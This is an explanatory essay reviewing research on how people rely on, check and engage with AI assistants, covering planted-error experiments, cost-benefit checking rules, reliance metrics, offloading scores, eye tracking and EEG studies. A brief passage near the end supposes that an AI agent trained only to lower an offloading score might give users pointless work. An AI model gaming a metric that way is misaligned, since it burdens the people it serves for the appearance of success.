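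*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, reports that Schemmer and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI performed better together than either would alone. The invented user gave up 12 right answers because of bad advice but still meets that standard, finishing with 68 right answers, compared with 55 alone and 65 for the AI. The review also reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, a difference that a single accuracy score would not have shown.

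Making people record a first answer has a drawback, because it makes them think about the question before they see the AI's answer, which Daniel never does. If a researcher made him write down the notice period before opening the summary, he would have to read the contract. The design can show how Daniel weighs advice against his own judgement, but not what he does when nobody asks for it.

### Money, feedback and the option to say "I don't know"

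Study 3 combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them made people override more wrong answers. Other researchers have varied them separately.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the fifth tested how much influence it still had.

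When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a chatbot 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, but the difference was not reliable. So people who had recorded their own answers and spent several minutes discussing them still could not tell from the conversations that the chatbot was always wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that trust began high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, instead of growing as the chatbot proved reliable.

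In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people and varied payment. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could decline to answer any of them. The chatbot was nearly always wrong on these questions, and in one experiment the researchers wrote its wrong answers in advance.

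One experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI were right 28% of the time and declined to answer 17% of the time. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and declined 1% of the time, and their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI were right 17% of the time. They asked for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, but still declined to answer only 2% of the time.

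Payment therefore helped a little in that experiment, while feedback made a large difference in the one by Jones and colleagues. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Study 3. That would be a problem for Daniel's employer, because nobody tells Daniel after each contract whether the summary was right.

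The option to decline also makes the results easier to interpret. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, someone who doubted the assistant but had no better answer might have submitted its answer anyway. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline, but hardly anyone did, even when a wrong answer cost money. Their participants were apparently not just guessing for lack of a better answer. They may still have thought about whether to rely on the chatbot, though, and concluded that it would know more about films than they did.

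### What can a missed error mean?

Planted errors measure attention best when anyone who looks can spot them. If the contract gives a notice period of 90 days and the summary gives 60, a person who compares them will see the difference. The puzzles were much harder. People working alone failed more than half of them in Study 1, so many participants could have studied the assistant's explanation carefully and still accepted it. Across the three studies, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw, replaced 19.7% with the right answer, and replaced 7.1% with another wrong answer. In those last cases, people had looked hard enough to disagree but could not solve the puzzle.

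The high error rate also makes the results hard to apply to ordinary work. Participants who noticed the assistant's frequent mistakes would have become more careful, so people might miss even more errors from a tool that is nearly always right. On the other hand, most participants had little to lose by being wrong, whereas Ruth and Daniel could lose their company money.

GPT-4o was already an old model when Shaw and Nave released their results in January 2026. Its age matters less because the researchers decided when it would be wrong, but a newer model might defend a wrong answer more persuasively. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot changed people's minds much more often than a bare statement of its answer did. Newer models also make different mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three more recent models, all three failed the hardest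 question but were often right on the others. A planted error that current tools would rarely make is a poor guide to which of their real errors people will catch.

How often people override wrong answers also varies a good deal between experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of wrong AI advice when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference chance could easily explain. Participants who saw Shaw and Nave's puzzles without payment or feedback overrode wrong answers about half as often. The 79.8% figure comes from one set of puzzles and one assistant, so employers shouldn't treat it as the share of errors their own staff will miss.

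Shimabukuro (2026), an essay written with the help of the AI model Claude, makes a similar criticism of the experiments. It argues that the puzzles are unlike most questions people ask AI, which often have no single correct answer. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the test captures a specific form of thinking and call for other tasks. The essay also points out that the puzzles prompt an immediate intuition, so the experiments can't isolate autopilot. This objection is fair, and it limits what the experiments can show about Daniel, who forwards summaries unread.

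Researchers could deal with some of these problems by testing afterwards whether people can solve the same puzzles alone. Anyone who can solve a puzzle alone but followed the assistant's wrong answer did not lack the ability. Researchers could also plant several kinds of error. A wrong notice period in the summary would show whether Ruth compared it with the contract, and a missing renewal clause would show whether she looked for things the summary didn't mention.

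Even if the error were easy to spot, missing it would show only that Daniel didn't compare the summary with the contract, not whether he had decided to skip the comparison.

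## When is it reasonable to accept an answer without checking it?

Daniel may have had a good reason to skip the comparison. Checking may not be worth the time if the assistant is rarely wrong and its mistakes are easy to fix. Shaw and Nave, whose participants followed most of the wrong answers they saw, concede that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". They think deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice in risk assessment, for example, or when there is a great deal of data. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about their research, makes the same concession for structured tasks in which AI is more accurate than people.

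Whether to check an answer depends on what the check would achieve and how much time and effort it would take, not only on whether the AI is more accurate than the user. Ruth might write worse summaries than the assistant and still easily spot a wrong notice period in one of its summaries. And someone who could do better than the assistant may sensibly accept its answer if a mistake would hardly matter.

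### The checking rule

A check is worth making when:

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a version of this rule from a model of a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. In this version, the loss avoided is net of the effort of redoing the work and allows for the chance that the worker's own attempt will also fail.

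Suppose that 2% of the assistant's summaries contain a serious error, that a five-minute comparison with the contract finds 60% of these errors, and that finding one saves 500 minutes of rework:

0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 minutes

The check takes 5 minutes and saves 6 on average, so it is barely worth making. If only 1% of summaries contain an error, it saves an average of 3 minutes, and Daniel does better to forward the page unread. The check saves more time than it takes when the error rate is above 5 ÷ (0.6 × 500), or about 1.7%.

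A reasonable policy can therefore let through errors that a check would have caught. Across 1,000 contracts with a 1% error rate, Daniel would let through ten errors, six of which he could have caught by checking. Rework on those six would take 3,000 minutes, but checking every contract would have taken 5,000. A researcher who looked only at the ten errors would conclude that Daniel was careless.

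Some tasks take much more effort to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can pay for itself even if someone reviews everything it produces, provided that checking is much cheaper than doing the work. Extracting dates from a form is one such task. In work that is mostly judgement, a proper check can take nearly as long as making the decision, so the user saves little time unless they check less carefully.

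People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. If users know the error rate and minimise total time, including later rework, they check less as the tool improves. The share of outputs with an undetected error then stays the same until the tool is so reliable that they stop checking. This exact result depends on the assumed search pattern, but it suggests that researchers can't conclude users have become careless just because as many errors get through after an upgrade as before. Users may have sensibly reduced their checking.

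### A policy of trust and a habit

On an ordinary day, a considered policy of forwarding summaries unread looks the same as a habit of doing so. The two should come apart when something in the rule changes:

| Contract | Average saving from a check | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual kind, with a 1% error rate | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| An error would cost ten times as much | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
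| A warning sign raises the chance of error to 5% | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| The summary links each term to its clause, which makes checking quicker | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |

The warning sign might be a mention of a side letter that nobody uploaded. If Daniel has a considered policy, he should forward the usual contract and open the other three. If he is acting from habit, he will probably forward all four. Ruth may also be acting from habit if she compares every clause of every contract whatever the stakes, although she might have good reason to think that the assistant errs more often than Daniel believes.

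Lijo ran an experiment along these lines on AI reviewers. A language model checked draft financial briefs containing nine figures, and its instructions gave the cost of looking up a figure and the cost of letting an error through. At those costs, checking every figure was worthwhile once the drafts' error rate exceeded 4.5%. When the stated error rate was 2%, the model checked no figures in about three-quarters of its reviews. When it was 10% or higher, the model always checked every figure. These results aren't evidence about people, who seldom know the costs so precisely, but researchers could give people a similar task and count how many figures they look up.

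Opening the right contracts doesn't prove that Daniel was thinking. A habit can include exceptions, as when someone opens every contract worth over £1 million because a former boss told him to. A thoughtful user, meanwhile, may forward a risky summary because nobody mentioned that the software had changed. Researchers would need to make the changes visible, include some that the user has no rule for, and ask afterwards what the user noticed. They would also need several contracts of each kind, since a user might open a single one by chance.

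As a rough example, people in Shaw and Nave's last experiment overrode more wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, so their acceptance was not wholly automatic.

### Trusting too much or trusting the wrong answers

Users who do check an answer still have to decide whether to trust the AI or themselves when they disagree with it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of counting every accepted wrong answer as overreliance, because someone who sensibly follows a very accurate adviser will sometimes accept a wrong answer. The practice also produces contradictions. In some experiments, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, yet most of their losses came from following it when it was wrong.

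Guo and colleagues consider only cases in which a person's own answer differs from the AI's. The person's reliance level is the share of these cases in which they go with the AI's answer. The appropriate level is the share in which an ideally rational person with the same information would do so. Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways to fall short of this ideal: following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), and following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

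Suppose a reviewer and the assistant disagree about 100 clauses, and one of them is right each time. The assistant is right about 90% of the 60 routine clauses but only 20% of the 40 unusual ones. These invented figures give the following results:

| Strategy | Routine clauses on which the assistant prevails | Unusual clauses on which the assistant prevails | Right answers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
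| Ideal choice | 60 | 0 | 86 |
| Best choice when following the assistant 70 times | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| What the reviewer does | 50 | 20 | 66 |
| Always following the assistant | 60 | 40 | 62 |

The reviewer gets 20 fewer answers right than the ideal. Following the assistant 70 times instead of 60 accounts for 6 of these (86 − 80), and choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it accounts for the other 14 (80 − 66). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain over always following the AI or never following it, whichever does better. Here that gain is 24 answers (86 − 62), so the reliance loss is 0.25 and the discrimination loss is about 0.58. Advice to trust the assistant less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

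Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from people failing to tell when the AI was likely to be right.

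In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that people would have done better by always following it than they did by using their own judgement, whatever explanations they saw. This supports accepting answers unchecked better than any invented example about a contract, because people's efforts to decide for themselves made the results worse.

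The size of the discrimination losses is less certain. The main analyses compared people with an ideal decision-maker who in effect knew which answer was right in each case, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious benchmark led to the same conclusions. Their framework also leaves out the time people spend deciding. Like other methods that need the person's own answer, it can't be used to tell whether Daniel relies on the assistant too much.

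### Guessing the error rate

The checking rule requires an error rate, which users rarely know. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people struggle to predict how a language model will do in one area from its successes and failures in another. Published accuracy figures may not help either. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that AI output is less dependable where the training data has gaps, so an error rate measured on American contracts may be too low for Kenyan ones.

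Users can estimate the error rate by checking, but it takes many checks to establish that the rate is low. By Lijo's rule of thumb, a user who wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold needs about 3 divided by that threshold in thorough checks that find no errors. For the break-even rate of 1.7%, that is about 180 summaries. Daniel's fifty accurate summaries are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, at which a check would save about 17 minutes. But if he would lose only 50 minutes to an error, the break-even rate rises to about 17%, and 18 error-free summaries would be enough. Daniel's record therefore justifies his policy for small contracts but not for large ones.

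The 95% standard is stricter than the rule, which requires only a best estimate. But when users are unsure, it is safer to lean towards checking. In Lijo's model, when errors take five minutes on average to find, someone who underestimates the error rate tenfold can lose about 33 minutes per task, compared with about 7 for someone who overestimates it tenfold.

Daniel also needs to keep checking contracts occasionally, because otherwise he can't learn that the assistant has got worse. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, argues that as errors become rarer, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping trust at the right level. The checking rule leaves out this benefit because it treats each contract separately.

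### Errors in unfamiliar cases

Even when the average error rate is low, some kinds of cases can have a much higher rate and need a check. Suppose that 90% of contracts are familiar, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% are unusual, with a rate of 5.5%. The average is 1%, and Daniel would check nothing if he relied on it. But a check saves an average of only 1.5 minutes on a familiar contract, compared with 16.5 on an unusual one, so he should check the unusual ones and forward the rest.

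This works only if he can recognise an unusual contract. Lijo describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary work but GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 26 to 31 minutes, depending on whether they had received an introduction to prompting, and were right 60% to 71% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could deal with each wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

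The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little point in checking because they had little at stake. Lijo points out that the published results fit either explanation. In both cases, users who can't tell which tasks are dangerous by looking at them will have to check some outputs at random.

### Losses that fall on other people

If Daniel passes on a wrong notice period, the legal department may do most of the rework. Suppose the error rate is 2% and an error creates 500 minutes of extra work, 100 of them for Daniel. A check takes him 5 minutes and saves him 1.2 on average, so he has no selfish reason to make it, even though it would save the company 6. Huang and colleagues show that workers in this position can check too little even if they have no bias or mistaken belief. In their model, a more capable AI can even make matters worse, because people who are poor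 at verifying may then delegate work they would have done better themselves.

Daniel should count everyone's losses when he decides whether to check, but researchers can't treat every failure to check as mindlessness. He may have thought it through and decided to let the legal department bear the risk. If so, we would expect him to start opening contracts when the rework would fall on him. A researcher who varied only the company's losses would mistake this selfish choice for habit.

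### When the thinking is the point

Some tasks lose their value if the person doesn't think about them. A student who submits a perfect AI-written proof hasn't practised proving anything, and a manager who signs an AI's assessment of an employee without reading it hasn't thought about the employee, even if the assessment is fair. The checking rule doesn't cover this loss because it is based only on errors. The rule is also hard to apply to personal advice, which, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, may have no clear standard of correctness.

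The benefits of checking could also include the value of thinking through the problem and of keeping any skill the person would otherwise lose. A trainee who needs to learn how renewal clauses work might be right to spend five minutes reading the contract even if the summary were certain to be correct. But checking may not be enough. Comparing a finished proof with the textbook is poor practice for writing one, so a student who needs that practice has to decide whether to ask the AI at all. It would be unreasonable for that student to hand over the whole proof, however low the AI's error rate.

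## Can engagement be read from what users do during a task?

If Daniel's employer recorded his screen, a manager could find out, without asking him or planting an error, whether he had opened the contract. The recording would also show how long he had the summary open, what he typed to the assistant and what he did with the reply. Researchers collect all of these traces, and some also track eye movements or record brain activity. But a trace shows what someone did, and people can do the same thing with very different amounts of thought.

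### Counting the steps that AI saves

Conversation records miss Ruth's checking because she does it in another window. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, get around this by logging every click and keystroke, along with screenshots. They then calculate how much of the task the person handed to AI:

1. A language model groups the log into steps, such as writing a prompt or testing a button.
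2. A second model, GPT-5.2, picks out the steps that involved an AI tool.
3. GPT-5.2 replaces each of those steps with the steps an average person would have needed to get the same result without AI.
4. The score is the share of steps that the tool saved:

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps actually taken) ÷ steps without AI

Suppose that summarising the contract without AI would take eight steps. Daniel takes two steps with AI: he asks for the summary and forwards it. Without AI he would take nine, eight to summarise the contract and one to forward the summary, so his score is (9 − 2) ÷ 9, or 0.78. Ruth also compares three clauses with the contract, so she takes five steps with AI and would take twelve without it. Her score is (12 − 5) ÷ 12, or 0.58.

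The score ranks Ruth and Daniel correctly but overstates how much Ruth offloaded. If the software counts her three comparisons as her own work, it keeps them in the version without AI, even though she would have had no AI summary to check there. Removing them would lower her score to 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure should give the one-hour group a higher score.

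| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of AI code kept | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental workload | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score detects a difference that measures of usage and self-reports miss. Neither the number of times people consulted AI nor the share of time they spent on it separated the groups, but the share of steps that involved AI did. The paper reports this last figure only as background, although it is simpler than the score and doesn't require anyone to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. The share of AI code kept was also about three times as high in the one-hour group, and a p-value of 0.072 in a study of 40 people is weak evidence that this measure doesn't work. The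 paper gives the measure's correlation with time pressure as 0.17, but that p-value would imply about 0.29.

The score also depends heavily on GPT-5.2's guesses. Both groups used AI in about the same number of steps, averaging 17 with one hour and 18 with four. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that GPT-5.2 replaced each of these steps with about eight unaided steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. If it had used five for both, the one-hour group would have scored about 0.33, and most of the difference between the groups would have disappeared. The guesses may be right, since people in a hurry could well ask for bigger pieces of work at once. People also rated over 85% of a sample of the guessed steps as at least moderately plausible. But the score depends on the number of steps, and GPT-5.2 could have listed too many even if each one was plausible.

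Someone can also get a high score for reasons unrelated to how much they thought. The comparison is with an average person, so an expert who could have done the job in two steps may get the same score as a beginner who needed ten. Every step counts equally, whether scrolling through a file or deciding how to structure a database. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that some mental effort leaves no visible step. A developer who studies the AI's code for five minutes and finds the flaw may add only one step to the log.

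After the task, the developers answered ten questions about how their own program worked. Those with higher offloading scores tended to do slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, well within the range of chance. It strengthened to −0.44 when Padmakumar and colleagues excluded the 11 participants (about 30%) who had offloaded a fair amount and still understood their code, but removing the people who least fit a trend nearly always strengthens it. Those 11 may be a real subgroup, because five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it. But a new study would have to identify such people before seeing their results.

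GPT-5.2 also labelled what the developers did with each AI output. The one-hour group reused it directly more often (25.6% of the time compared with 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%). Under the labelling instructions, the model should usually choose "reuse" even if the person verifies the output after copying it, so Ruth and Daniel would get the same label. It should choose "reject" when later steps show no clear sign that the person used the output. A developer who reads an explanation, understands it and carries on working could therefore count as having rejected it.

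### Coding conversations

When researchers have only the conversation, they usually code it. They divide the transcript into messages or longer passages, define the behaviours they are looking for, and have people or a language model label each part. If Ruth asks the assistant which clause sets the notice period, a coder would label that as questioning. If she tells it that a side letter changed the period to 60 days, she is correcting it, and if she asks it to list only the terms that survive termination, she is directing it. The score is usually the share of messages or conversations with a given label.

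Some schemes give each message several labels. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction*, label what the student wants to learn, what the prompt is for and what kind of thinking it shows, then look at which labels occur together and in what order. The order can matter a good deal. A student who attempts a proof and then asks for criticism is working differently from one who asks for the proof and then asks what it means, even if both ask the same number of questions.

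*From Consumption to Collaboration* (Holstein, Diener and Spitzer, 2025) proposes a framework for open-ended tasks, such as planning a business, where answers can't be marked right or wrong. It distinguishes exploration, which is looking for new possibilities, from exploitation, which is developing an idea the user already has. Either is constructive when users ask follow-up questions that build on earlier replies, bring in their own experience or challenge the AI's suggestions, and detrimental when they passively take in the replies. The framework gives each conversation two scores between 0 and 1, one for the share that was exploration and one for the share that was constructive.

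To illustrate the framework, the researchers made up a conversation about a market analysis tool and had GPT-4o classify the user's seven prompts. It labeled four of them as exploration and five as constructive. One of the two it labeled as detrimental began "Just tell me" and asked for the best pricing strategy. A user might write that out of laziness, but might also have a strategy in mind and want an independent answer to compare it with.

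The scoring rule also needs work. Holstein and colleagues define the scores as shares of segments, with a new segment starting whenever the user switches between exploration and exploitation. The two kinds of segment therefore alternate, so in any conversation with several switches the exploration score will be close to a half, however long the user spends exploring. Their example avoids this problem by counting prompts instead. They say the framework still needs testing on real conversations.

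Luo and Yin followed 11 university students who used AI for assessed work over a semester and coded their dialogues with it, according to *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (Fan and Liu, 2026). Only 12% of the dialogues they analysed showed agentic engagement, which included challenging the AI's output and directing its help towards what the assessment required. *Agentic Engagement with Educational AI Chatbots Among Pre-service Teachers* (Chaaban, Jung and Jansen, 2026) defines the term more broadly as students' intentional efforts to shape their learning environment.

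Students weren't necessarily mindless in the other 88%. Luo and Yin also coded other kinds of engagement, including cognitive engagement (thinking about the material) and metacognitive engagement (thinking about one's own thinking). A student who asks for a definition, gets a good one and checks it in a textbook has nothing to challenge. With only 11 students, one or two who enjoy arguing with a chatbot could also account for much of the 12%.

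*The AI Fluency Index* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, covers far more conversations. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours that are supposed to show skilled use of AI, 11 of which can be observed in a chat. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify each of the 11 as present or absent in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Some of these conversations produced what Anthropic calls artifacts, such as documents, code or interactive tools.

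| Behaviour | All conversations | With artifacts | Without artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on or refines earlier replies | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions the AI's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People may question a finished-looking document less because it looks finished, which would fit Salomon's finding that people try less hard with material that seems easy. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that people may test the code or show the document to a colleague outside the chat. The low figure for checking facts in the chat is therefore not an estimate of how often people check them overall.

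Anthropic also reports that people questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they refined earlier replies, compared with 3.2% of the others. It advises users to stay in the conversation. Part of this difference could come from conversation length alone. If people had a 4% chance of questioning the AI in any message, they would do so at least once in about 12% of three-message conversations and 34% of ten-message ones, even if they were no more critical in the longer ones.

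The sample also leaves out people like Daniel, who asks for a summary, gets it and leaves, because it includes only conversations with several exchanges. Anthropic found similar results across days of the week and six languages, which suggests that the labelling is consistent, but it reports no comparison with human coders to check whether the labels are right.

### The reasons behind accepting and editing

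These records also leave out people's reasons. Lee and Yu sorted what their students had written about accepting or adapting the chatbot's suggestions and found that the students judged suggestions by eight standards: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the assignment, fit with the audience, practicality, creativity, fairness and ethics.

An edit rarely shows which of these standards the student applied. Someone who rewrites a lesson activity because it doesn't suit her pupils may never have asked whether its facts are right. One student was open to all of the chatbot's suggestions but planned to check the facts and think through the practicalities afterwards. A coder who had only the conversation would see no objections from this student. Another student thought the recommendations could improve a presentation but wanted to run trials before deciding. This student's thinking was good, but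 most of it was still to come when the student recorded a decision.

Lee and Yu could tell these students apart because their chatbot asked everyone to explain their decisions. Some of the explanations may have been thought of only after the decision, but a researcher can still learn more from a short reason written at the time than from a record of who clicked "accept". Many approval logs for AI agents contain only that kind of record.

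### Time and gaze

Timing is the easiest measure here to record, since most software already logs when someone opens a page and when they act on it. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 400-word summary takes about 100 seconds to read, so a user who forwards it after six seconds can't have read it all.

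Reading time is better evidence that someone didn't read a page than that they did, since Daniel might have the summary open for 100 seconds because he is on the phone. But a short time can also be reasonable. A contracts lawyer might need only ten seconds to check the renewal date, if that is the only line that matters, and even someone who spends six seconds may be following a sensible policy for low-value contracts.

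Eye tracking shows where people look during that time. The tracker shines infrared light at the eyes, films the reflections and works out where on the screen the person is looking. Software then separates fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot for roughly a quarter of a second, from the quick jumps between them. Researchers mark areas of interest, such as the notice period in the summary and the matching clause in the contract, and calculate how long people look at each and how often they switch between them. Switching is the most useful sign of checking, because someone comparing the two would look back and forth. Ruth would do this several times, while Daniel would never look at the clause.

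However, people can look at something without taking it in. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one of the scans. Twenty did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it while concentrating hard on the search for cancer. Ruth could likewise look at a side letter's new notice period without taking it in while searching for the liability cap.

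Looking at a text for longer can even be a sign of inattention. In 2010 Erik Reichle and colleagues tracked four people's eyes while they read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility*. When the readers' minds wandered, their fixations grew longer and depended less on how long or common the words were. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that researchers should measure whether people's eye movements respond to the text, as well as how long they look at it.

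### Brain activity during essay writing

The best-known attempt to measure engagement from brain activity is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in June 2025 as a preprint, before peer review. They recruited 54 people from universities in the Boston area and split them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. In each of three sessions, everyone had 20 minutes to write an essay on a topic from the SAT, an American university admissions test.

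The participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which record small voltage changes on the scalp through electrodes. From these signals, the researchers estimated connectivity, meaning how much the activity at one electrode helps predict activity at another shortly afterwards. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, weaker in the search engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

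The researchers also interviewed participants after each essay. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays. Participants could expect the quoting question in later sessions, so their answers in those sessions may partly reflect preparation.

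Eighteen people came back for a fourth session and wrote about a topic they had covered before. The nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and the nine who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity in some frequency bands than people who had written unaided throughout. Seven of them failed to produce a correct quotation, compared with one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that relying on AI builds up "cognitive debt", meaning that it saves effort now but weakens thinking later.

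The fourth session supports that idea only weakly. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, pointed out in The Conversation that the group without tools had already practised writing unaided three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study. The difference could be an effect of practice. A fairer test would have the former ChatGPT users also write three unaided essays before comparing the groups. In the same session, eight of the nine people who had just switched to ChatGPT could quote correctly, so using it need not prevent recall, although they had already thought about the topic unaided.

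In a later comment on the preprint, Stankovic and colleagues criticised its small sample, EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting of results and lack of transparency. The EEG analysis matters because the original researchers made so many comparisons. The 32 electrodes form 992 directed pairs (32 × 31), which they compared in several frequency bands. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, chance alone would produce about 50 apparent differences in each band at the usual threshold of 0.05.

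Even if the connectivity results are right, they wouldn't show that ChatGPT users thought less critically, because the groups were doing different things. Someone writing without tools has to come up with ideas, recall examples and hold half-finished sentences in mind, while someone using ChatGPT spends more of the time reading, choosing and copying. We would expect their brain activity to differ even if both were thinking carefully. Ruth's brain activity would presumably also differ between writing a summary herself and comparing one with a contract, and comparing them is how she catches the error.

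Connectivity is also not specific to critical thought, since it can change with memory load, movement, visual attention and practice. To link it to critical thinking, researchers would need to give everyone the same AI-written essay, plant errors in it, and see whether brain activity during reading predicts who catches them. Kosmyna and colleagues have asked journalists not to report that AI makes people stupid or causes "brain rot".

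The recall results are easier to interpret than the EEG results. People who can't quote a sentence minutes after submitting it probably didn't write it, and may not have read it closely. But someone can examine an argument carefully and still forget its wording, so poor recall is better evidence of how people engaged with the sentences than of how carefully they thought about the argument.

### Privacy and performance

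A more complete record contains more private information. A recording of Ruth's screen would show her checking, but also her messages, any passwords she displays, and the supplier's confidential terms. Ruth may agree to the recording, though an employee can find it hard to refuse. The supplier and the people who write to her have not agreed to it. In the offloading study, the researchers also sent screenshots to an outside company's language model for analysis. Gaze and EEG data can be even more sensitive because they may give clues about a person's health or tiredness.

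Anthropic dealt with the problem by using a tool that summarises conversations, and its analysis contains no personally identifiable information. But this meant nobody could ask the users who didn't question a document whether they had tested it elsewhere. Researchers could reduce the conflict by recording only what they need. For example, they could find out whether Ruth opened the contract by logging that one file, without filming her whole day.

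Scoring people's engagement also gives them a reason to fake it. If Daniel's bonus depended on how often he challenged the assistant, he could type "Are you sure?" after every reply. If it depended on reading time, he could leave the summary open while he did something else. He could lower his offloading score by scrolling through the contract without reading it, because the extra steps would count as his own work. All three scores would improve, but he would still miss a wrong notice period.

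Software could learn to do something similar. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest using the offloading score to train AI agents that discourage overreliance. An agent trained only to lower the score might give people pointless work, since every extra step they take without AI lowers the score. Employers who want to use these traces would do better to compare them with something harder to fake, such as whether Daniel catches a planted error.

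## Does what users remember and can do afterwards show how engaged they were?

A week after Ruth and Daniel sent their summaries, their manager could ask each of them how much notice the company has to give, without letting them look at the summary. Daniel never read it, so he could only guess, and leaving it open on his screen would not have helped. Ruth compared the notice period with the contract, so she might remember it. But she may also have forgotten it, since people forget for many reasons besides inattention.

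### Recall, explanation and unaided work

After people use an AI tool to summarise a contract, for example, researchers can ask them to recall a sentence or figure from their work, or to explain in their own words why the renewal clause matters. Researchers can also take the tool away and set a similar task, such as summarising another contract.

Recall is the easiest to score, but someone can remember a 90-day deadline without knowing what happens if the company misses it. Explanations show more about understanding, though they favour articulate people. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which students who programmed with AI finished faster and felt more confident but had trouble explaining their own solutions. An unaided task is the best test of skill, and comes closest to measuring what Salomon and his co-authors called the effects of a technology. Performance on the task also depends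 on what people could do before they used the tool, so researchers need an earlier test or a comparison group.

These tests are relevant to engagement because people tend to remember what they have thought about. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* that people often remember material longer if they have to produce it or retrieve it from memory, even if this makes them perform worse at the time. Someone who lets AI produce the material should therefore remember less of it. It is riskier to conclude from poor memory that the person didn't think.

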